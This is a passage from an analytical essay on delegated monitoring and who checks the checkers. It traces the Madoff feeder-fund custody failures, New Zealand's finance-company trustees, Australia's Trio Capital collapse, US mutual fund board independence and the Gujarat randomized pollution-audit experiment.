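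The order did not include a fine. UBS would have to pay damages for breaches of its duty, but only subject to Luxembourg law, any valid contract terms to the contrary and the decisions of the courts. Wall Street Diary's *LuxAlpha Madoff victims barred from suing UBS* (2010) reported that investors had filed more than 100 lawsuits. In a test case with ten claimants, a Luxembourg court ruled that investors could not sue UBS themselves and had to go through the fund's liquidators, even though UBS was supposed to be watching on the investors' behalf.

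The CSSF had also relied on information from the parties it oversaw. It approves a fund's prospectus and founding documents, but the firms involved keep the operating memoranda, in which they agree who does what. In November it protested that the professionals involved had never told it openly about Madoff's role. But a regulator that asks a fund who holds its assets, without also asking the holder, will learn the truth only if the fund is honest.

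### Primeo: each checker relied on the next

The evidence on Primeo is better, because a Cayman court heard both sides over four months, including 10 factual witnesses and 17 experts. Bank Austria had promoted and managed the fund from its start in 1994 and had nominated most of its directors. Bank of Bermuda (Cayman) was the administrator, but it passed most of the work to a sister company in Luxembourg that was also Primeo's custodian. HSBC bought the group in 2004, and the Privy Council calls the Luxembourg company HSBC throughout its judgment.

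By 2002 senior people at Bank of Bermuda were worried about Madoff. The board of the group's fund-services business informally decided to ask the accounting firm KPMG to confirm independently that the assets existed, but never hired it to do so. KPMG produced reports in 2006 and 2008, but it relied on information from HSBC and Madoff's staff without verifying any of it.

Bank of Bermuda instead had EY's clean audit opinion on Primeo each year. EY in turn relied on the work of Friehling & Horowitz, which audited Madoff's firm. Picard describes Friehling & Horowitz as a three-person practice in a strip mall, with one licensed accountant, an assistant and a semi-retired colleague in Florida. Its owner, David Friehling, pleaded guilty in 2009 to filing false audit reports.

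In early 2005 EY lost faith in Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, and was inclined to resign unless it could do audit work at Madoff's firm itself. That could have ended the fraud nearly four years earlier. HSBC agreed to give EY written confirmations of what Madoff held, and EY accepted them. But HSBC took the figures from Madoff and had no information of its own. Pullinger, Tracey and Khanbhai, lawyers for the HSBC companies, noted that the confirmations had Madoff's account statements attached.

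From then on, Bank of Bermuda took reassurance from EY's opinions when it valued Primeo, EY based those opinions on HSBC's confirmations, and HSBC relied on Madoff. The chain was also circular, because the company that wrote the confirmations was doing most of Bank of Bermuda's work as administrator. HSBC's lawyers argued that EY had known where the figures came from and signed anyway. The Privy Council did not think this excused Bank of Bermuda, which had also known where they came from.

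The trial judge, Mr Justice Jones, ruled in 2017 that Bank of Bermuda had been negligent from 2002 in valuing Primeo from a single source, and grossly negligent from May 2005. Its contract made it liable only for gross negligence. The defence's expert had testified that administrators commonly relied on one source. Jones accepted that this might happen when a bank runs its own in-house funds, but said that the manager, custodian and administrator of such funds are at least likely to be separate companies. He found that Madoff's arrangement was unique among hedge funds and that its risks must have been obvious to everyone involved.

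Jones also found that HSBC should have recommended safeguards. Madoff claimed to hold his customers' shares at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central store for American securities, and their Treasury bills at the Bank of New York. HSBC could have asked for separate accounts at each, in Madoff's name but marked for Primeo or for HSBC's clients, with notices and statements sent straight to HSBC. HSBC's lawyers stressed that the Bank of New York account would not necessarily have prevented the fraud. But Jones found that Madoff would have refused such requests because he feared exposure, according to *Primeo v HSBC* (Hayden, 2017), a summary by Primeo's own lawyer. A competent custodian would then have resigned or renegotiated its terms.

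### Why Primeo recovered nothing

Primeo's liquidators claimed about $2 billion. Jones dismissed the whole claim, mainly because he was not persuaded that the directors would have left Madoff if Bank of Bermuda and HSBC had done their jobs. Ogier's *Primeo v HSBC* (2017) explained that, in his view, Primeo was committed to Madoff and would simply have moved to another Madoff feeder fund. He also held that most of the claims were brought too late and that the loss belonged to two other funds, Alpha and Herald. Primeo had exchanged its direct investments for shares in Herald, another feeder fund, in May 2007. If the claim against Bank of Bermuda had succeeded, he would have cut the damages by 75%, because Primeo's directors and advisers knew the risks and had ignored them.

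That reasoning is hard on the investors. Overseers who neglected their duty did not have to pay because the fund's directors would probably have ignored a warning. But the bank that sold the fund had chosen most of those directors, and the investors bore the cost of their bad judgement.

The appeals overturned much of the judgment but did not change who paid. In 2019 the Cayman Court of Appeal lowered the reduction to 50% and disagreed with Jones's view that Primeo would have gone back to Madoff through another fund. It still dismissed the case, holding that the loss was Herald's and Alpha's to claim. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands, rejected that reasoning in 2021 and gave its final decision in 2023.

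By then Primeo's strongest remaining claim rested on its contract with HSBC. HSBC had formally made Madoff's firm its sub-custodian in August 2002, and the contract made HSBC liable for whatever that firm did wrong, even if no one had been careless. The Privy Council agreed that Primeo had suffered a real loss every time it sent Madoff cash. But Primeo withdrew $25.25 million more than it put in between August 2002 and May 2007, so the Privy Council calculated its loss for those years as zero.

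For example, suppose a fund gives Madoff $100 million in the 1990s, then after 2002 adds $10 million and takes out $30 million. When the scheme collapses, the rest of its balance is worthless, yet it has made no net loss since 2002. Primeo argued on appeal that HSBC had become responsible in 2002 for the whole balance shown on Madoff's statements, which would have made the claim far larger. The judges refused to consider this because Primeo should have raised it at the trial.

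For the same reason, they rejected a new argument that better information would have given Primeo a chance of getting out, so the finding on causation stood. They also confirmed that Bank of Bermuda had been grossly negligent and that 50% was the right reduction, because Primeo had hired the bank to value the fund. The appeal formally succeeded in part, although Mondaq's report was titled *Privy Council Dismisses Primeo's Final Appeal In US$2bn Madoff Litigation*.

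### The public supervisor

Some people at Access noticed that no independent custodian held the assets. In testimony that Picard quotes, a former partner said the firm always answered this worry by pointing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Madoff was a registered broker, so "the SEC was in there doing their monitoring".

In *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, found that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, enough to raise the question of whether Madoff was trading at all. Several came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and concluded that they were impossible. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never took the basic step of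 verifying the trades with an independent party.

Examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came close to catching Madoff. They drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, the clearinghouse that would have held his shares. He later told Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, that he had expected to be caught, since a single call would show that the shares weren't there. The investigators did not follow up.

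Kotz found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff had influenced the SEC staff who examined him. Examinations could fail without the bribed inspector in Tirole's model. Inexperienced staff looked for lesser offences, such as trading ahead of customers, and accepted Madoff's answers even when they contradicted one another. Madoff then told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some took that as proof that he was honest, which gave them another reason not to check for themselves. A public supervisor can end the regress of monitors only if it does its own checking.

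### The repair: UCITS V

After the scandal, Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, publicly compared Luxembourg's system unfavourably with France's, though both countries applied the same 1985 directive on funds. According to Opexia's *Deposit bank responsibilities and the risks involved*, the Luxembourg minister Luc Frieden replied by describing the depositary's duties more broadly than people in Luxembourg then understood them.

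The European Union settled much of this with the UCITS V directive, which it adopted in 2014 and which member states had to apply from March 2016. If a share or bond in custody is lost, the depositary must promptly return an identical one or its value, even if a sub-custodian lost it. The depositary avoids liability only if it proves that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss and that it could not have avoided the consequences. Contract terms that limit this liability are void, and investors can claim against the depositary directly, provided that nobody is compensated twice or treated unequally. Under the implementing rules, a security also counts as lost if the fund's ownership of it never existed, as with everything Madoff claimed to hold.

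Under these rules, the waiver on Luxalpha's subscription form would have had no effect, and investors would not have needed to prove that UBS had been careless. The promise from Access that Picard describes would not have reduced what UBS owed investors. At best, it would have let UBS ask Access, a much smaller firm, to reimburse it. A bank facing a liability that large has a strong reason to demand evidence from the DTC or to turn the client away, as BNP Paribas apparently did under looser rules.

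The directive's conditions for choosing a sub-custodian are less reassuring. The depositary must have an objective reason for delegating and must check the sub-custodian carefully before and after appointing it. The sub-custodian must keep the fund's assets separate, be under effective supervision, and have an outside auditor periodically confirm that it possesses them. Madoff might have met many of these conditions on paper, since the SEC supervised him and Friehling & Horowitz audited him. UCITS V also still allows a fund's manager and depositary to belong to the same banking group, although some of their board members must then be independent.

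The liability rule would not have helped Primeo either, because Primeo was a Cayman fund outside the UCITS system. Even a European fund could lose its investors' money the way Primeo did after May 2007, and the rule would not cover the loss. Primeo owned shares in Herald and Alpha, and HSBC kept those shares safe, but the money behind them was gone. The rule also does not cover assets that exist but are overpriced or hard to sell.

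## Reform after trustees and boards failed: New Zealand, Australia and the United States

The European Union responded to the Madoff fraud by making depositaries pay for lost assets. New Zealand, Australia and the United States had scandals of their own and tried other reforms. New Zealand kept its private trustees but appointed a regulator to supervise them. Australia had abolished the separate trustee in 1998 and made one company responsible for the whole fund. American funds rely on a board of directors, and their regulator, the SEC, tried to make those boards more independent of the firms that manage the money.

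### New Zealand's finance companies

A finance company borrows from the public, usually by selling debentures that pay fixed interest, and lends the money to property developers, small businesses and people buying cars. New Zealand law required each finance company to appoint a trustee, a private firm that monitored it for investors and enforced a contract called the trust deed. RNZ (2009) counted five corporate trustees, which oversaw every non-bank lender that wanted to raise money from the public.

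Dozens of New Zealand finance companies collapsed from 2006. *NZ finance company collapses (2006–2012)* (2013), published by the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), the market regulator since 2011, lists 51 that went into receivership or liquidation or froze payments. Parliament's commerce committee counted 45. It estimated that the failures had affected between 150,000 and 200,000 depositors, who would probably lose more than NZ$3 billion (Brandon, *New bill to restore investor confidence*, 2012). An academic paper, *How and why did regulatory governance fail finance company directors* (2018), gives a much higher figure of $8.5 billion from more than 60 collapses.

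In principle, the depositors had some of the protections described in Diamond's theory. They held debt, so a missed payment would show them that the company had failed. But much of the lending was for property, where loans tend to go bad together, and a missed payment comes too late for anyone who has not already withdrawn. The trustee was supposed to notice trouble before a payment was missed.

The Registrar of Companies, Neville Harris, told the commerce committee that the trustees had failed in that role. According to NZ Herald's *Trustees open to change after finance company report*, at least 25 of the failed companies had used two firms, Perpetual Trust and Covenant Trustee. This doesn't prove that these two were worse than the other three, because they may have had most of the clients. Having many clients did not make the two firms strict, contrary to what DeAngelo's argument would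 suggest, and a finance company in trouble had no reason to leave a lax trustee.

The trustees said in their defence, RNZ reported in March 2009, that the companies had misled them and they had been forced to go "foraging for information". This defence has some merit, since Harris also found that some of the companies' own directors had been misled or poorly informed. But a trustee that learns of trouble only when the company admits it adds little to what investors could have found out. Jane Diplock, who chaired the Securities Commission, the regulator of the time, said that new rules had recently strengthened the trustees' powers. She thought the practice of finance companies paying their trustees directly still needed review.

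### Licensed supervisors

New Zealand's Parliament changed the system in 2011 with the Securities Trustees and Statutory Supervisors Act. A firm now needs a licence from the Financial Markets Authority (FMA) to act as a "supervisor", the legal term for a firm that monitors a fund or a company that borrows from the public. To renew its licence, the supervisor must satisfy the FMA every few years that it is still fit to do the job. The FMA can also take a supervisor to court on behalf of investors.

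The FMA first used that power over a failure under the old regime. Viaduct Capital was a small finance company whose trustee was Prince & Partners. From November 2008 the government guaranteed its investors' deposits, as it did for many lenders during the financial crisis. In February 2009 the trustee received information about a proposed takeover of the company. Prince & Partners later admitted that it should have asked how two businessmen and a firm called Hunter Capital were connected, and taken independent legal and accounting advice on whether the deal broke the trust deed. It also accepted that the deal was not in the investors' interests.

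The Treasury, which would have to pay if Viaduct failed, commissioned reports on the company from the accounting firm PwC. These pointed to possible breaches of the trust deed and to a shortage of cash to repay investors, and the government withdrew its guarantee. The trustee, whose job was to check on Viaduct, had a warning from a competent outsider at no cost to itself, but it admitted that it failed to investigate. It had much less to lose than the Treasury did.

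Viaduct went into receivership in May 2010 owing $7.8 million. According to FMA (2017), the Treasury repaid $7.3 million of that, and investors who had put money in after the guarantee ended were owed $515,000. Neither group of investors was likely to sue, because most had their money back and the others had too little at stake to pay for a long trial. In 2014 the FMA sued in place of the investors and the Treasury. Luxalpha's investors, by contrast, had to rely on the fund's liquidators.

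The two sides settled on Friday 18 August 2017, one working day before a five-week trial was due to start. Prince paid $4.5 million. Before interest, that was about 64% of the $6.99 million the FMA had claimed for losses from the takeover, or 85% of the $5.31 million it had claimed in the alternative for losses connected with the guarantee. The settlement needed a judge's approval, which van Bohemen (2017) gave in *Financial Markets Authority v Prince & Partners Trustee Company Limited*. He thought the published admissions would show supervisors the standard of care that investors could expect, and would deter others from behaving as Prince had.

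The deterrent is weaker than it looks. Prince had meant to contest how far a trustee's duties go, but it settled, so no court ruled on the question. The payment also came seven years after the collapse, and the Treasury got most of the money (Young, 2017, *FMA 'satisfied' with $4.5m settlement*). Still, Prince had to pay a large share of the loss its neglect caused, which neither UBS, under the regulator's order, nor Primeo's administrator had to do.

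### Who checks the supervisors, and who pays them

The FMA has published short summaries of its last two rounds of relicensing. The International Monetary Fund had asked it in 2016 to make sure that supervisors took a consistent approach to fund managers. In *Key findings from the recent re-licensing of supervisors* (2018), the FMA judged supervisors' monitoring "currently sufficient on a reactive basis". Supervisors had become better at responding when a manager raised a problem, but the FMA wanted them to look for problems that managers had not raised. It also found that they needed a clearer idea of which changes at a manager were important.

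All five supervisors that reapplied in 2022 received licences for another five years. The FMA's *Key findings from the 2022 re-licensing of Supervisors* (2023) reports that they were monitoring more actively and had experienced boards. The regulator still wanted better records of how those boards challenged management, plans for replacing senior staff, and enough people in compliance teams to test controls regularly.

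These findings concern how a supervisor organises itself. Neither summary reports whether a supervisor had caught or missed any actual misconduct, and nobody seems to have tried anything like Rahman's planted violations. Unlike an investor, the FMA can read a supervisor's files, but it still judges the work mainly by its process. Its main threat, refusing to renew one of the five licences, is also hard to use, because many funds would need a new supervisor at once and only four firms could take them on.

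Neither summary discusses who pays the supervisors, although Diplock had raised the question in 2009. Funds such as KiwiSaver schemes, New Zealand's retirement savings plans, must still appoint their own supervisor. The 2011 Act therefore left the commercial relationship largely unchanged and relied on licensing to outweigh a supervisor's incentive to please its clients. A supervisor may lose one client's fee by upsetting that client, but it would lose all its fees if it lost its licence. Those fees act as the bond DeAngelo described, with a regulator to enforce it, and the bond works only if the regulator discovers neglect and is willing to act on it.

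Supervisors are also responsible for the custody of fund assets, which the Madoff case showed to be crucial. PwC reviewed custody for the FMA in 2019, again because of questions from the International Monetary Fund. Scoop's *FMA releases findings of MIS custody review* (2019) reports that 99.95% of the assets of the retail funds it examined were in proper custody, but that the arrangements were inconsistent and there were doubts about their independence. In June 2026 the FMA opened a wider review of the custody rules, which it called "complex, fragmented and uneven", according to Chapman Tripp's *FMA begins major review of custody regulation* (2026).

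### Australia: one company answers for everything

Until 1998 an Australian fund had a management company and a separate trustee to watch it. Several property trusts failed or froze withdrawals in the early 1990s, and investors discovered that the manager and the trustee could each blame the other. In 1993 *Collective Investments: Other People's Money*, a report by the Australian Law Reform Commission and a government advisory committee, proposed replacing the pair with a single operator liable for everything. The Managed Investments Act 1998 made this change. The operator is called the responsible entity, and it is liable to investors even for the acts of firms it hires.

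The reform made it clearer whom to sue, but it removed the one outsider whose main job was to watch the operator for the investors. Parliament replaced that outsider with several weaker checks. The responsible entity writes a compliance plan explaining how it will obey the law and the fund's own rules, and an auditor checks each year whether it followed the plan. Outsiders must also form a majority on either its board or a compliance committee. It usually hires a custodian to hold the assets. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) supervises the responsible entity. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises pension funds, called superannuation funds in Australia, except for small self-managed ones, which the tax office regulates.

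### Trio Capital

In November 2003 a group that included Shawn Richard bought a reputable fund manager called Tolhurst. ASIC gave it a new licence in March 2004 as part of a change in the licensing system. The licence belonged to the company, and ASIC made no checks when a licensed company changed hands, so nobody examined the buyers. They renamed the company twice, and by 2009 it was called Trio Capital.

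Trio was the responsible entity for a set of investment funds, most of them legitimate, and also the trustee of several pension funds that invested in them. One of the investment funds, the Astarra Strategic Fund, was valued at about A$123 million, had more than 6,000 members and purportedly invested in overseas hedge funds. Richard was a director of the firm that managed it and, through other companies, the ultimate owner of Trio, the fund's operator. He also sat on Trio's investment committee at various times.

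*The structure, operation and collapse of Trio Capital*, a report by an Australian parliamentary committee, describes how money left the fund. The manager emailed Trio an instruction to invest in a particular hedge fund. Trio forwarded the email to the custodian, which sent the money the same day to the Hong Kong bank account of a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. In return, Trio's investors got a contractual right to receive assets later, and the value of those assets depended on five offshore funds. A former director of the manager testified that Trio discussed investments only once, before the first of them, and after that only passed on instructions.

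Trio's administrators said the hedge funds were fraudulent, and Richard's lawyer accepted in court that the scheme diverted investors' money overseas in return for large undisclosed payments. Richard went to prison in August 2011.

John Hempton, who ran the investment firm Bronte Capital, was the first person to raise the alarm, though he had no duty to investors in the fund. He wrote to ASIC in September 2009 because Astarra's returns were suspiciously smooth during market turmoil, and ASIC opened an investigation the next month. Super Review reported that the committee criticised APRA for carrying out five reviews between 2004 and 2009 without taking any enforcement action. As with Madoff, an outsider had seen in the returns what the supervisors missed. But Hempton wrote well after the money had gone, and he was unsure whether there had been a fraud.

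### What nobody had checked

The Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the collapse of Trio Capital* (2012) found that investors had misunderstood what each monitor did, especially the custodian. Trio had used a company in the ANZ banking group as custodian, and later National Australia Trustees, part of another large bank. An investor who saw such a name in a fund's documents might reasonably have thought that the bank was guarding the money. ANZ told the committee that a custodian owes its duty exclusively to the responsible entity, must act on a proper instruction, and has no role in choosing or valuing investments.

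So the custodian worked for the firm that investors needed it to watch. In the Parliament of Australia's *The 'expectation gaps' and some possible remedies*, the committee concluded that a custodian "does virtually nothing to protect the funds of investors" and makes no independent checks before sending money abroad. The banks explained that a custodian may be unaware that assets do not exist until someone asks it to get the money back. One bank suggested a law requiring custodians to tell a regulator when that happens. The committee proposed dropping the word "custodian" from fund documents, perhaps in favour of "Manager's Payment Agent". Money Management's *Custodians do 'virtually nothing' to protect investors* (2012) reported that the custodians' trade association acknowledged the gap in expectations but defended its members.

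The auditors had narrower duties than investors believed. The accounting firm WHK audited the accounts, and KPMG checked the compliance plan. KPMG argued that an audit gives reasonable assurance but no guarantee, and that the public wrongly expects auditors to check every item and detect all fraud. The committee accepted that this gap between expectations and duties existed but was alarmed by its size. It found that an auditor's approval of a fund's financial statements did not necessarily mean that the underlying assets existed. When an auditor judged a compliance plan and committee to be effective, this essentially meant only that they existed.

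The 1998 Act relied on the compliance committee to make up for the loss of the trustee. In Trio's case, an outside majority on such a committee would have had little to work with, because its information came from the responsible entity. Morningstar also rated the fund using data from Trio, which it did not verify. APRA told the inquiry that it relied on auditors to check what firms reported to it, and pointed to the clean audit opinions of 2007 and 2008. The inquiry described the whole system as "built as it is on the responsible entity acting honestly". Unlike Primeo's monitors, which had relied on one another in a circle, Trio's all relied directly on the firm they were supposed to be checking.

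A second fund, ARP Growth, lost about A$53 million belonging to 74 investors. InvestorDaily's *PJC lays Trio collapse blame on regulators* (2012) puts the total loss at $176 million, the combined value of the two funds, and attributes it all to fraud. APRA instead blamed ARP's losses on the failure of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the financial crisis. The committee thought that the adviser who recommended the fund had either set out to defraud his clients or wilfully ignored the evidence. Either way, he had valued ARP's main holding himself, by a method with no reasonable basis, while taking more than $2 million in undisclosed payments, and Trio used his figures to price the fund without anyone checking them.

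Compensation depended on how people had invested. A government scheme, funded by a levy on other pension funds, covered more than 5,000 members of APRA-supervised pension funds. Around 690 people and firms that had invested directly in Astarra got nothing from it. They included about 285 self-managed pension funds, small private schemes whose members act as their own trustees. Many had not known that they were outside the scheme. The committee recommended a large-print warning on the tax office's website, though it admitted that a warning would not lead people to do the forensic work needed to catch such a fraud. This is the ordinary problem of delegated monitoring, and telling investors about it does not reduce the work of doing their own checks.

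### The reforms of 2026

The government accepted 13 of the committee's 15 recommendations in April 2013. More than a decade later, Australia was still debating many of the same weaknesses. The collapse of the Shield and First Guardian funds affected 11,000 people and A$1.2 billion, according to HSF Kramer's *Funds Update for 20 February 2026* (2026). By then Australians had about $2 trillion in managed investment schemes, and ASIC had 3,587 of them on its register.

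In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to require a majority of outsiders on every responsible entity's board and end the option of choosing a compliance committee instead. Its reasoning, according to Hall & Wilcox's *In-depth analysis of Treasury's MIS reform proposals*, was that directors who had not recently worked for the operator and had no material interest in it would bring "detached supervision" and reduce conflicts of interest. The Treasury also wanted to ban most deals between the operator and related companies. Taylor (2026), in *Mulino's MIS review is back to the future*, pointed out that a government review begun in 2023 had covered much of the same ground and was officially still under way.

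The responses followed commercial interests fairly closely. Equity Trustees' *Submission to Australian Government, The Treasury* (2026) supported outside majorities and a minimum of $2 million in capital for operators. Equity Trustees acts as the responsible entity for fund managers that do not own one, so rules that make it harder to run an in-house operator would bring it business. HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises the industry, preferred to keep the choice between a board majority and a committee (*Funds Update for 6 March 2026*, 2026).

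In August the government appeared to drop both the outside majorities and the ban on related-party deals. Soljo, Nikoloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Treasury unveils measured policy responses to Shield and First Guardian collapses*, listed the remaining measures for responsible entities, which will have to tell ASIC when they freeze or limit withdrawals and, from July 2027, hold more capital. Auditors of compliance plans will have to follow mandatory standards, 14 years after the Trio inquiry found that these auditors' approval meant little.

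The government was tougher on pension fund trustees, which choose the investments their members can buy. It plans to raise the maximum civil penalty for breaking their core duties from $872,600 to $18.2 million. ASIC would be able to order a trustee to start compensating members when an investment fails and there is reason to suspect the trustee neglected its duties. The minister said trustees that had broken their obligations would have to repay members' full capital losses. Soljo and colleagues, lawyers whose clients include financial firms, asked whether it was fair to make the trustee pay on suspicion when other firms might share the blame.

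Like the European rule for depositaries, this gives a monitor a large loss to fear. Capital requirements give it much less to lose. An operator with the $2 million that Equity Trustees suggested would have had less than 0.2% of the amount involved in the Shield and First Guardian collapses. If that is all it can lose, it has little reason to spend money on checking, and investors can recover little from it.

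### American fund boards

American mutual funds have had outside directors for more than 80 years, the remedy that Australia appears to have dropped. A mutual fund usually has directors but no staff of its own. A management firm sets up the fund, chooses its first directors and runs it for a fee. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires at least 40% of the directors to be independent of that firm. After an initial period, the directors, including a majority of the independent ones, must approve the firm's contract every year. They can also dismiss the firm.

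That is more power than a New Zealand trustee or an Australian custodian had. Directors very rarely use it to replace a manager. One reason is fair, since investors who bought a Fidelity fund wanted Fidelity to run it. But a manager that knows it will keep the contract has less to fear from the directors when they discuss its fee.

In September 2003 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, announced that the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners would pay $40 million to settle accusations of improper trading in mutual funds. A tip from a former employee of the family business behind Canary had started the investigation, which soon spread to several of the country's best-known fund companies.

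One of the abuses was late trading. A mutual fund sets one price a day, at 4 p.m. in New York, and an order that arrives later gets the next day's price. Canary illegally arranged to place orders in the evening at the 4 p.m. price, so it could read the evening's news and buy only when the news was good.

The other abuse, market timing, exploits prices that are out of date. For example, an American fund might hold Japanese shares that were worth $100 million when the Tokyo market closed, many hours before New York's. By 4 p.m. in New York, events have made them worth $101 million, but the fund still values them at the Tokyo prices. A trader puts in $10 million and sells the next day, when the price has caught up. He owns one eleventh of a fund worth $111 million, so he takes out about $10.09 million. His $91,000 profit comes from the other investors, who are left with $100.91 million instead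 of $101 million. Timing was not illegal in itself, but some fund companies told the public that they discouraged it while they allowed it for favoured traders, sometimes in return for large deposits in other funds that earned the companies fees.

The directors were supposed to stop managers from favouring one client at the expense of the rest, but they depended on those managers for most of what they knew about trading in the funds.

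In 2004 the SEC voted three to two to require that independent directors make up three quarters of a fund's board and that one of them chair it. The rule applied to funds that relied on certain exemptions from the 1940 Act, as most did. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In June 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the SEC had the authority to impose these conditions but had not properly considered their cost or whether disclosing who chaired the board would be enough. Eight days later, just before its chairman left office, the SEC adopted the rule again without inviting new comments. In April 2006 the court threw the rule out because the SEC had relied on cost figures that the public had no chance to dispute. The SEC has not adopted it since.

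### What studies of boards can show

The court ruled on the SEC's procedure, which left open whether independent boards protect investors, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, Tufano and Sevick (1997) found that American funds charged lower fees when their boards were smaller, when more of the board members were independent, and when directors sat on the boards of many other funds run by the same company. They also found some evidence that funds that paid their independent directors more charged investors higher fees. In *Do Independent Directors and Chairmen Matter?*, Ferris and Yan (2007) studied fund companies just before the 2003 scandal. They found that neither the independence of the board nor that of its chair was related to how well the funds performed or to whether the company became involved in the scandal.

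The link with fees does not prove that independent directors bargain harder. A management firm that wants to treat investors well may both charge them less and appoint more outsiders. If that explains the link, adding outsiders to other boards would change nothing. The link with directors' pay has the same problem, because a large, complicated group of funds may have to pay both its managers and its directors more. To test the effect of independence, a researcher would need some boards to become more independent for reasons unrelated to their managers. The SEC's rule could have provided part of such a test, but the court struck it down.

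Ferris and Yan's result doesn't prove that boards are useless. Scandals are rare, which makes even a large effect hard to detect. If 6% of fund companies with less independent boards had a scandal and only 3% of the others did, a study would need roughly 750 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, and the whole American industry had only several hundred. An effect on performance is even harder to detect. If an independent board saved investors 0.2 percentage points a year and fund returns typically differed from one another by 5 points, it would take almost 10,000 funds in each group to detect the saving in a single year's returns. Fees vary much less. If they typically differ by 0.4 points, about 63 funds in each group would be enough to detect a saving of the same size. Researchers were therefore more likely to find an effect on fees than on scandals or performance,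 whether or not boards do anything about misconduct.

The legal definition of an independent director excludes people with certain ties to the management firm, but it allows that firm's friends and directors who owe their seats to it. Khorana, Tufano and Wedge (2007), in *Board Structure, Mergers, and Shareholder Welfare*, studied a decision in which directors have a clear personal stake. When a poorly performing fund merges into another company's fund, its directors may lose their seats. Boards with a larger share of independent directors tolerated less underperformance before agreeing to such a merger, and the effect was strongest where every director was independent, well above the three quarters that the SEC had wanted. Better-paid directors were less likely to approve a merger that would cut their pay substantially.

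## Who pays the monitor: the Gujarat audit experiment and credit ratings

Most of the monitors in the fund scandals got their jobs from the firm they watched, and their fees from that firm or the fund it ran. Company auditors work on the same terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, listed food safety, timber, health care and carbon offsets among the other markets that rely on outside auditors. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

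This arrangement can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose half the auditors in a market are strict and half are lenient, and all of them report what they believe. Each year 40% of the strict auditors' clients and 10% of the lenient auditors' clients leave, and each picks a new auditor at random. In the long run the lenient auditors will have 80% of the clients. Some psychologists also argue that an auditor who is deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial even by trying.

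### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has the country's two most polluted industrial clusters, and its pollution control board is responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, because the board's own inspections appeared to be failing. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The firm's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and the board.

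The court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It also let the board strike off auditors for false reports. But the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Three visits to a typical textile plant, with laboratory analysis, cost about 40,000 rupees, yet plants said they paid 24,000 on average. People in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

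Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the rules for 233 of the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed such an audit. They chose the 233 at random and left the other 240 under the old rules. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small margin.
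- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules and found that the auditors' false readings bunched just under the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been keeping their pollution just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.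 Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many results just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers assigned them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from better firms replacing worse ones.

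About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

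The reductions came from the worst polluters, which fits how the board punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

### What the experiment cannot separate

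Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the accuracy pay each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one, even if the fee came from a pool. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of the measurements would still have to cut corners.

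The timing offers some evidence that accuracy pay affected what auditors reported. The pollution they reported at plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise that change, so something else might have caused the jump.

Higher fees alone probably did little. Under the new rules, an auditor who did the work spent about 26,000 rupees more than one who invented the readings, while the average fee was only 21,000 higher. On average, honest work under the new rules therefore paid less, after expenses, than inventing readings under the old ones. Auditors may still have expected to lose future work if they cheated, and that threat would have acted like the control rent of Diamond's banker, but only because someone was now checking.

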